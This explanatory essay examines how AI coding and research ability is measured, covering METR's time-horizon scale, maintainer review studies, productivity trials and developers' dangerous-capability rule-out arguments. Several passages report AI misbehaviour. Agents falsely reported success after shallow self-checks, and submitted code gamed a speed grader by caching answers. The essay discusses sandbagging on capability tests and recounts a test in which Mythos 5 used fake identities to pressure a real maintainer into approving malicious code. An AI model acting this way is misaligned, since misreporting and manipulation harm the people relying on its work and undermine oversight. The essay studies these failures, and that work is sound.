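In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns code written in C into instructions a processor can run. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The agents' 100,000-line compiler can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

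Each agent claimed a job by writing a small text file, did the job, combined its changes with the others' and looked for the next one. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's, so that different agents ran into different bugs. The agents wrote the compiler without his active help, but he spent most of his effort on tests and feedback like this.

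A project like this has no single score. Carlini ran the compiler on standard test suites, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of them. Carlini then tried it on real programs such as databases and the game Doom. The suites could easily have missed the difference between Opus 4.6, which built this compiler, and the previous model, Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had also built a compiler that passed large test suites, but unlike Opus 4.6's, it couldn't compile any large real project.

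The real programs also showed what Opus 4.6 couldn't do. Its compiler relies on GCC for an early stage of booting Linux on x86 processors, because its own code for that stage exceeded 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Even with every optimisation on, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with every optimisation off. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke features that had worked, and Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations without much success. Willison (2026) notes in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

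Claude had no internet access during the work, but it had almost certainly seen the source code of other C compilers in training, so the project is weaker evidence that it can write new kinds of software. The project also can't be used to rank models. Kapoor and colleagues warn that two runs of such a project by the same agent may differ more than runs by different agents.

### Building on one's own code

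New features kept breaking old ones in Carlini's project, and none of the tests described so far would measure that problem well. An agent that fixes a SWE-bench issue starts from code that experienced people wrote, and it never has to build on its own design decisions. Zeng and colleagues built a benchmark in which each step starts from the code the agent left in the previous one. It has 69 projects with 5 to 15 steps each, and the agent has two to four hours for each step. In one project, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the Lua programming language, then updates it one version at a time to 5.5.

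Where possible, the graders use material that existed before the benchmark, such as the official tests for each version of Lua, to avoid the kinds of fault found in Verified and Pro. They also have to prevent code from exploiting the way they measure results. In a project to speed up a cryptography library, an early version of the grader could overstate the speed of code that stored its answers and returned them when the same input came up again. One function appeared 194 times faster this way, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The graders now change the inputs every time they run the function.

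A project counts as solved only if the agent passes every step. In November 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 18.5% of its attempts. Projects averaged about eight steps, so a model that passed each step 82% of the time would get roughly that result if the steps were independent. The low score is therefore compatible with fairly good work on individual steps. But the projects varied in difficulty, since 38 of the 69 went unsolved by all nine models in four tries.

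Scores on the benchmark can still rise a lot, but it can't yet separate the leading models. The second-best model solved 17.8% of its 276 attempts, two fewer than Opus 5.5. When agents failed, they had often checked their work only against their own expectations, stopped early and reported success. Codex had a simpler version of this problem in 2021, when it couldn't reliably tell which of its answers were correct.

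### Would the projects accept the code?

Even a perfect set of tests checks only what the software does. The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which proposed changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified to review 296 solutions by five AI models as they would review any other proposal. The maintainers didn't know whether a solution came from a person or a model.

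Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 percentage points below their automatic test scores. Roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

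Some of these solutions had only stylistic problems, while others broke different parts of the program or failed to fix the issue at all. The kind of problem depended on the model. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each passed the tests on 60 to 63 of the 95 issues. But METR found GPT-5's code substantially worse in quality than that of the Claude models, a difference the test scores did not reflect.

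METR also found that approval by maintainers rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. That result is shaky, because the difference shrinks to four points a year, with a very large margin of error, when counting only models that held the record when they came out, and it reverses in one of the three projects.

The agents had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so we can't infer from the results how often maintainers would accept code from the models of late 2026. The results do show that, for the models METR examined, code could pass the tests and still not be acceptable.

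### Do programmers work faster with AI?

A solution that a maintainer would reject can still save time if a programmer can quickly repair it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which METR tested this. Sixteen developers listed real jobs they wanted to do on projects they had worked on for five years on average. The projects had about 1.1 million lines of code each. For each of the 246 jobs, in effect a coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

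Jobs took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut job times by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut them by 20%.

The best models of that time could solve about half of the issues in Verified on their own, but that success rate doesn't show whether they save developers time. Suppose a job takes two hours by hand, and AI succeeds half the time. If a developer spends 40 minutes giving instructions and checking the result, and does the job by hand when the AI fails, the average is 100 minutes. If instructing and checking takes 80 minutes, the average is 140 minutes, which is longer than doing the job by hand. Checking probably takes longer on a large project with strict standards, the kind Becker and colleagues studied.

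They warn that their result may not apply to other developers, other projects or later models. The choice of jobs may also have affected the result. A participant explains in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that some jobs seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. Large, open-ended jobs also seemed to the participant unsuited to the study, although AI might have helped more with those.

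This problem became much worse in the follow-up. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 jobs. AI now appeared to shorten jobs by 18% for the original developers (with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% shorter to 9% longer). Both intervals include zero effect.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its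 data very weak evidence of how much more.

The trouble arose partly because programming had taken a new form. The trial's design assumes that a developer does one job at a time and can say how long it took. By late 2025, some participants were running several agents at once, or doing unrelated work while waiting for one to finish, and they found it hard to say how long any one job had taken. Some also chose different jobs because they had agents to do them, so the time saved on a job no longer corresponded to the value of what they produced.

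METR (2026) has since also surveyed people about how much AI increases their speed and, separately, the value of what they produce. Surveys are cheap and can cover work that is hard to time, but METR acknowledges that people struggle to answer these questions accurately. In the 2025 trial, the developers' own estimate of the effect of AI was off by about 40 percentage points.

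## Can the length of human work serve as a lasting scale?

No ordinary benchmark works for comparing a coding model from 2021 with one from 2026. The new model would solve nearly everything in HumanEval, and the old one would fail every project in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark. In March 2025 METR proposed a scale that covers both. It rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to finish it, and each model by the length of task it can complete. Researchers could replace the tasks as models improve and still report results in the same unit.

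### From human times to a time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the work takes skilled humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check.

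METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took to do the task while checking it for faults.

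The model then attempts every task six times. Before these runs, researchers choose the software around the model and fix spurious failures, using a separate set of tasks. After the runs, they look for cases in which the agent exploited the scoring and correct those scores. Finally, they fit a logistic curve, which can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(β log₂(t / H)))

where P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and H is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls each time the length doubles. Educational testers' model of a single question has the same shape, but here the logarithm of human time takes the place of the question's difficulty.

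Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. An eight-hour task is three doublings longer than that horizon, so the exponent is 1.8 and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + 6.05), or about 14%. If we set P to 0.8 and solve for t, we find that the 80% horizon is 2.3 halvings below the 50% horizon, or about 12 minutes.

| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
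| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The gap between the two horizons can be wider than this. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a slope of about 0.4. If a manager had relied on the "nearly five hours" figure and given the model five-hour jobs, about half would have failed, even if the jobs were just like METR's tasks.

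The horizon also differs from the time an agent can work alone, because it is based on how long tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person two hours in well under an hour.

Tasks that take people about equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been close to 50% on each task, six runs would have given the same result every time on only 3% to 5% of them.

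### One scale from half a minute to twelve hours

The best argument for the scale is how much progress it can measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates in round numbers. They rise from tasks that take people about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a 1,440-fold increase overall.

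A test with tasks of a single length could not have tracked that growth. If all its tasks took people four minutes and every model had a slope of 0.6, GPT-4 would score 50%, o1 88%, GPT-5 96% and Opus 4.6 99%. The score would rise by 11 percentage points from o1 to Opus 4.6, while the horizon grew eighteenfold. METR avoids this ceiling by adding longer tasks. Their lengths are also measured in minutes, so results from different years can go on one chart.

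That chart shows a fairly steady exponential trend. In the original data, from 2019 to 2025, the best model's horizon doubled about every seven months. A percentage score can't grow exponentially for long, so no ordinary benchmark could have shown such a trend.

### When the long tasks ran short

Human working time has no upper limit as a unit, but any actual set of tasks does. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the estimates took people eight hours or less and that the best models could already do many of them.

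In early 2026 METR released version 1.1, which has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily exploit it. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

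The larger set narrowed the uncertainty for a while. The upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate under the old version to 2.3 times under the new one. But Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, calls the benchmark nearly saturated. By Cotra's count, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of its 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four reliably.

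To see why the interval becomes so wide, suppose the longest tasks on a test are 20 tasks of about 16 hours each, and a model solves 60% of them. With a slope of 0.6, its 50% horizon would be about 26 hours, which is longer than any task it has tried. By chance, the model could easily have solved 50% or 70% of them instead, and the estimate would then be 16 or 43 hours. The slope is uncertain too, and a slope of 0.3 with the same 60% success rate would imply a horizon of 41 hours. METR can estimate a model's 50% horizon accurately only when it has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, including many that the model fails.

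An interval from 5.3 to 66 hours spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the rate METR had measured since 2023. Lee reports that METR's David Rein warned, "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An evaluator with such unreliable measurements can't use the horizon to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

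Version 1.1 also showed that the readings depend on which tasks of a given length METR uses. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, though neither model had changed. METR switched to new testing software at the same time, but a comparison of the old and new software on the same tasks showed that the switch explained little of the difference.

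Because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose, the trend became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Hours of human work are therefore a less fixed unit than they seem, because an "eight-hour task" can be easier or harder for a model depending on who collected the tasks and why.

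### The update of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, METR published new estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, the new test set has tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work relevant to AI research.

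The exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the time horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This doubling time, about 110 days, is within the confidence interval of METR's earlier estimate of 131 days for the period since 2023, so it isn't clear evidence of a further speed-up.

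Even people who follow these measurements closely had expected less. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Models reached roughly 40 hours, the length of a working week, before December.

At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. If the best models now have horizons of about 40 hours, METR will need tasks of about 400 hours by late 2027 to find the 50% point, and longer ones to find tasks that models usually fail. Timing three people on one 400-hour task would cost $180,000 at $150 an hour. METR assumed that rate for its newer "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI achieve the same improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The task would also take each person ten weeks, and a new generation of models might arrive in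 that time. METR will probably have to rely on estimated human times even more than it did in version 1.1.

The models did much worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The second result is easier to interpret because it includes a human comparison. For the first, it would help to know how often METR's staff accept one another's ideas, since the maintainers in its SWE-bench study rejected even some human solutions. If researchers discard most human proposals for evaluations, a count of zero is less striking. A count of zero also can't show whether one model came closer to success than another.

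Both tasks are hard to place on a time scale. A person can spend an afternoon designing an evaluation and produce a good one or a poor one, and more hours don't reliably make a poor one good. The time horizon works best when skilled people who put in the required hours usually succeed, because the hours then indicate how demanding the task is.

### How well does METR know the human times?

Only a few people attempt each task, and critics have asked how reliable their times are. The most useful answer so far comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 29, 2026), which recalculated the horizons while treating each human time as uncertain. METR's calculation treats the average as exact.

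The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less certain. Their confidence intervals became 14% wider, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. The true value of a reported ten-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about four to 23 hours.

A systematic error like that doesn't affect the doubling time, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. If every task takes people twice as long as METR believes, every horizon doubles, and the whole line on a logarithmic chart moves up without changing its slope.

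METR also leaves out failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes people. Someone who gives up after six hours might have needed ten, so averaging only the successful attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, the horizons rose by between 28% and 47%, so leaving them out seems to have led METR to understate what models can do.

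METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled testers, which would bias the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data. Suppose the testers were typical professionals on one-minute tasks but worked twice as fast as typical professionals on 16-hour tasks. Correcting for this would make the 16-hour tasks count as 32 hours, so progress from one minute to the longest tasks would span 10.9 doublings instead of 9.9, and the doubling time would be about 9% shorter. That is a small change over the whole period, but a bias limited to the longest tasks would distort the most recent growth more.

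Another problem is that the same task takes some people longer than others. METR's testers know the field but not the particular code, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who works on the code every day would often be much faster. METR acknowledges this and warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as a day of an experienced employee's work.

### Is every doubling equally hard?

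The formula assumes that going from three minutes to 30 is as big a step for a model as going from 30 minutes to five hours, since both are tenfold increases. Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using results for 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. He replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve fitted to the data.

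The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks that take a few minutes. A model could therefore raise its horizon from three minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours.

Going by the dates in Lee's list, the horizon grew more slowly on this flat stretch than on the steeper part of the curve, so the flat stretch doesn't seem to explain the rapid growth on METR's chart. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a horizon of about four minutes, and o1 in December 2024 with about 40. The horizon took 21 months to cross the stretch that should have been easy, or 6.3 months per doubling. From o1 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it grew from 40 minutes to 12 hours, all on the steeper part, and doubled about every 3.4 months. Even if Opus 4.6's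 true horizon was at the bottom of its interval, each doubling took less than five months. If Fithian's curve is right, the recent acceleration in ability was larger than METR's chart suggests.

Fithian's curve is based on version 1.1, so it can't show whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate for tasks that take several weeks. He recommends publishing similar plots with each new set of time horizons, so readers can check whether longer tasks are harder for AI.

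### Sixteen minutes inside OpenAI

METR's main estimates all come from tasks prepared for testing. Lee points out that real work is often connected to other work, its goals may change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. In autumn 2026, AI companies began to publish figures on how often agents succeed at the work of the companies' own researchers, and these figures look very different from METR's estimates.

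In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. METR-style estimates at the same success rate were 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure.

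Naam derived those estimates from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, not from METR measurements. Naam converted the scores using a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, although the two figures are for different companies' models.

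Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used. Company staff know their own code, and Naam says people had estimated that experts in a particular field could be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. If the full factor of ten applies, the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps shrink to about threefold and fourfold.

The choice of 80% also matters. Suppose our model with the 60-minute horizon works at a company where one request in ten is impossible, whatever its length. Its success rate can't exceed 90%. Its 50% horizon falls only from 60 minutes to 46, but its 80% horizon falls from 12 minutes to about five. A modest number of vague requests and broken tools can therefore lower the 80% figure a lot, so Naam's adjustment is reasonable and its exact size matters.

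The figures for longer jobs in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* allow a rough comparison at a 50% success rate. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we assign each group a length in the middle of its range and draw METR's curve through each month's two points, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months.

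The same curves give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. The October figure is close to Naam's, but both figures are extrapolated from jobs of several hours down to a few minutes and could easily be wrong. They fit Naam's observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than was forecast from METR's data, but not METR's expectation that horizons at higher levels of reliability will follow a similar trend to the 50% horizon.

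METR had already accepted much of this criticism. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work. It also reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. METR defends the trend with its own follow-up study, which found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons were much longer in some fields than in others.

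OpenAI's figures support that defence at 50%. The horizon inside the company was far below a working week, but it grew at a rate fairly similar to METR's. Real work therefore gives some support for using METR's chart to judge how fast coding agents are improving, but someone who uses it to decide which jobs to hand over without supervision could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Is length what changes from one form to the next?

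The time a task takes a human is a good scale for the move in coding tests from functions to repositories to whole products, because the tests got longer along the way. Longer tasks also test some of an agent's skill at recovering from its errors.

Other differences between forms have little to do with time. On OpenAI's internal work, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Task length may explain some of the spread if monitoring jobs are shorter than coding jobs, but it can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proved a famous conjecture, did badly on the short games of ARC-AGI-3.

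How easily work can be checked seems to matter at least as much as how long it takes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make it easier to train models. The researchers caution that progress may not have sped up similarly on work without such checks. METR's results on designing evaluations and judging arguments are consistent with that, though two kinds of task are too few to establish a rule.

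Tasks also differ in how much background they require. METR writes tasks that a newcomer can do, to make the comparison between people and agents fair. A two-hour job for someone who has spent three years on a project may depend on conversations and decisions that nobody wrote down, and an agent without access to them can fail no matter how long it works.

METR defines a task as a coherent unit that nobody can easily split, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks. This prevents evaluators from inflating the horizon with repetitive work. But a team of agents has to divide a large project well, and the number of hours one person would take doesn't indicate how hard the project is to divide.

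Cotra notes that agents have built web browsers and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months, and that they did so better than their measured horizons, read literally, would suggest. Carlini's agents had a steady supply of test results to guide them. METR's figure was too low for projects like this and too high for the jobs of OpenAI's researchers, most of which were much shorter than building a compiler.

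METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A buyer therefore needs a horizon for the relevant kind of work, measured on tasks with a similar amount of background and similar ways to check the result. Within one kind of work, longer tasks can extend the scale as long as someone can afford to time people doing them. When the work itself changes, the evaluator has to collect new tasks and new human times, and the old horizon only weakly predicts where the new one will start.

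## What can tests still rule out once models pass them?

AI developers also use test scores to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Several have adopted safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or automating AI research, and call for stronger protections once a model has them. Developers can't test a model by letting it help build a real weapon, so they give it easier tasks and reason that if it fails these, it can't do the dangerous thing either.

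Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In early 2026, ASL-4 applied to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic chose benchmark scores that such a model should easily exceed. If a new model scored below them, Anthropic could rule out the capability and release the model with ASL-3 protections.

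### The argument, premise by premise

Call the dangerous capability D and the test task T. The argument has three premises:

1. Any model that has D can also do T.
2. If this model could do T, it would have done so in the test.
3. The model failed T.

It follows that the model lacks D. If the model passes, the third premise is false and we can't conclude anything about D. For example, a person who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, but most people who can swim a length can't swim the Channel either.

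The first premise may hold for one form of a capability and fail for another. Suppose D is speeding up AI research and T is finishing a research project alone. A model that fails T may still help human researchers work much faster, so D doesn't require T.

The second premise depends on elicitation and on whether the model tries. A model that recognises a test might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a check for sandbagging on tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test and examined how it then behaved.

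Neither premise is ever certain, so a failed test changes a probability:

P(D | fail) = pm / (pm + (1 − p)h)

Here p is the probability of D before the test, m is the chance that a model with D fails, and h is the chance that a model without D fails. Suppose p is 10% and h is 80%. If a model with D would fail only 5% of the time, a failure lowers the probability of D to 0.7%. If D hardly depends on T and a model with D would fail half the time, a failure lowers the probability only to 6.5%.

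In the first case, a pass would raise the probability from 10% to about 35%, which is a real warning. But once nine in ten harmless models can also do T, a pass raises it only to about 10.5%, so the evaluator learns almost nothing. Failing an easy task is the most reassuring result, but models soon pass easy tasks. Harder tasks stay useful for longer, but failing one is less reassuring because a dangerous model is more likely to fail it too.

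### Opus 4.6 and the sixteen researchers

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's tests of the model's research ability included a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified and two internal sets of AI research tasks, such as training a language model and writing a compiler. Anthropic reported that the model had "roughly reached" the scores it had set for a straightforward rule-out. gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026) quotes a blunter passage, in which Anthropic says the model had saturated most of the automated tests and that these no longer helped rule out ASL-4.

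One of the tasks was to speed up a kernel, a low-level program that runs on AI chips. Opus 4.6 made the kernel 190 times faster with the standard software around it and 427 times faster with an experimental set-up, according to hugobowne in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic treats a 300-fold gain as equal to about 40 hours of an expert's work, so the model passed that mark only with the experimental set-up. An evaluator who had tried only the standard set-up would have relied on a false second premise.

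The decision then rested mainly on staff impressions of the model's work on long, complex tasks and on a survey. Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the entry-level job, and they said no.

Anthropic had good reason to survey people who had used the model. They had worked with it on real projects with unclear goals and unfinished code, which few benchmarks include, and a survey takes days while a new benchmark takes months. But METR (2026) concluded in May that the results gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

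The missing answer matters less than the other faults. If 16 randomly chosen employees all say no, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 17% of the staff would say yes. With 15 answers, that limit rises to 18%. Either way, the result is only evidence of what the staff believe, and they could all be wrong. The developers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged how AI affected their own speed, and asking ten times as many developers would not have corrected a shared mistake.

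METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed that the risk was very low because of what people had learned since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. Evidence like this is useful, but it arrives too late to inform the decision to release a model.

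METR also objected to the question because AI could greatly speed up research before it could replace a researcher. Even a correct "no" from all 16 would not have ruled out such a speedup.

### Mythos Preview and a new threshold

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a striking leap in many benchmark scores. Anthropic still considered catastrophic risks low but acknowledged, in a passage quoted on Hacker News (2026), that this conclusion "involves judgment calls" because the model saturated many of the company's most concrete, objectively scored tests. On the kernel task, Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speed-up with the standard software, passing the 300-fold mark without a special set-up. Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available.

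By August, Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says the new threshold is met when AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. It counts AI that assists researchers as well as AI that replaces them, which answers METR's objection. But no test of a single model can show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the speedup also depends on the company's people, computers and other models.

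Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, put the speed-up below a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than before, partly because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate.

### Biology and cybersecurity

Tests of other dangerous capabilities also became more realistic. Written questions about virology are a natural first test of biological risk, since a model can't share knowledge it lacks. But a good score doesn't show that the model could help a novice through laboratory work, which depends heavily on practical skill and on noticing what has gone wrong.

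For Opus 4.6, Anthropic therefore used written tasks alongside red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and uplift trials, which typically compare people working with the model to people working without it. An uplift trial is much closer to the feared situation than a quiz is, because the danger would come from a person and a model working together.

A small uplift trial can rule out only a large effect. Suppose 20 people work with the model and 20 without, and four in each group succeed. The success rates match, but the 95% margin of error is about 25 percentage points, so the model might still have raised the success rate from 20% to nearly 45%. Cutting the margin to five points would take about 490 people in each group. Such trials can take months, and a developer may have replaced the model by the time they end. They also remain proxies, because researchers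 can't ethically let participants make anything dangerous. If people write better laboratory plans with a model's help, we still don't know whether they could carry them out.

Cybersecurity tests started with contained exercises, such as breaking into a deliberately weak website. Opus 4.6 saturated Anthropic's set of these tests too, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results on real software, including the Firefox browser and programs from OSS-Fuzz, a service that checks open-source code for bugs.

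A model that finds a working attack on real software has shown the dangerous capability itself, at least for that program. So realistic tests are better than exercises at proving that a capability exists, but not much better at proving its absence, because a model that fails on one program might succeed on another, or on the same one with a bigger budget.

Making tests more realistic also makes them more dangerous. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to an account of a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm. In the card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic says it is less certain about the risks because of recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity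 tests.

### Low risk because the models are limited

Outside reviewers have begun to check how developers reach their conclusions. In October 2026, three METR researchers examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals that people had not intended (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training.

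They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication, but did neither. The reviewers' agreement with Anthropic's conclusion is also likely to become outdated, because it rests on what the models can't do, and Anthropic's best tests of that had already begun to saturate. If the next models are much more capable, the same safeguards would have to justify the conclusion without evidence that the models lack dangerous capabilities.

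### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had far better access for its next study. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the improvement came from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, figures on code and spending on agents, and about 15 interviews.

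Benchmarks still provided the main public measure of progress. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its models' scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

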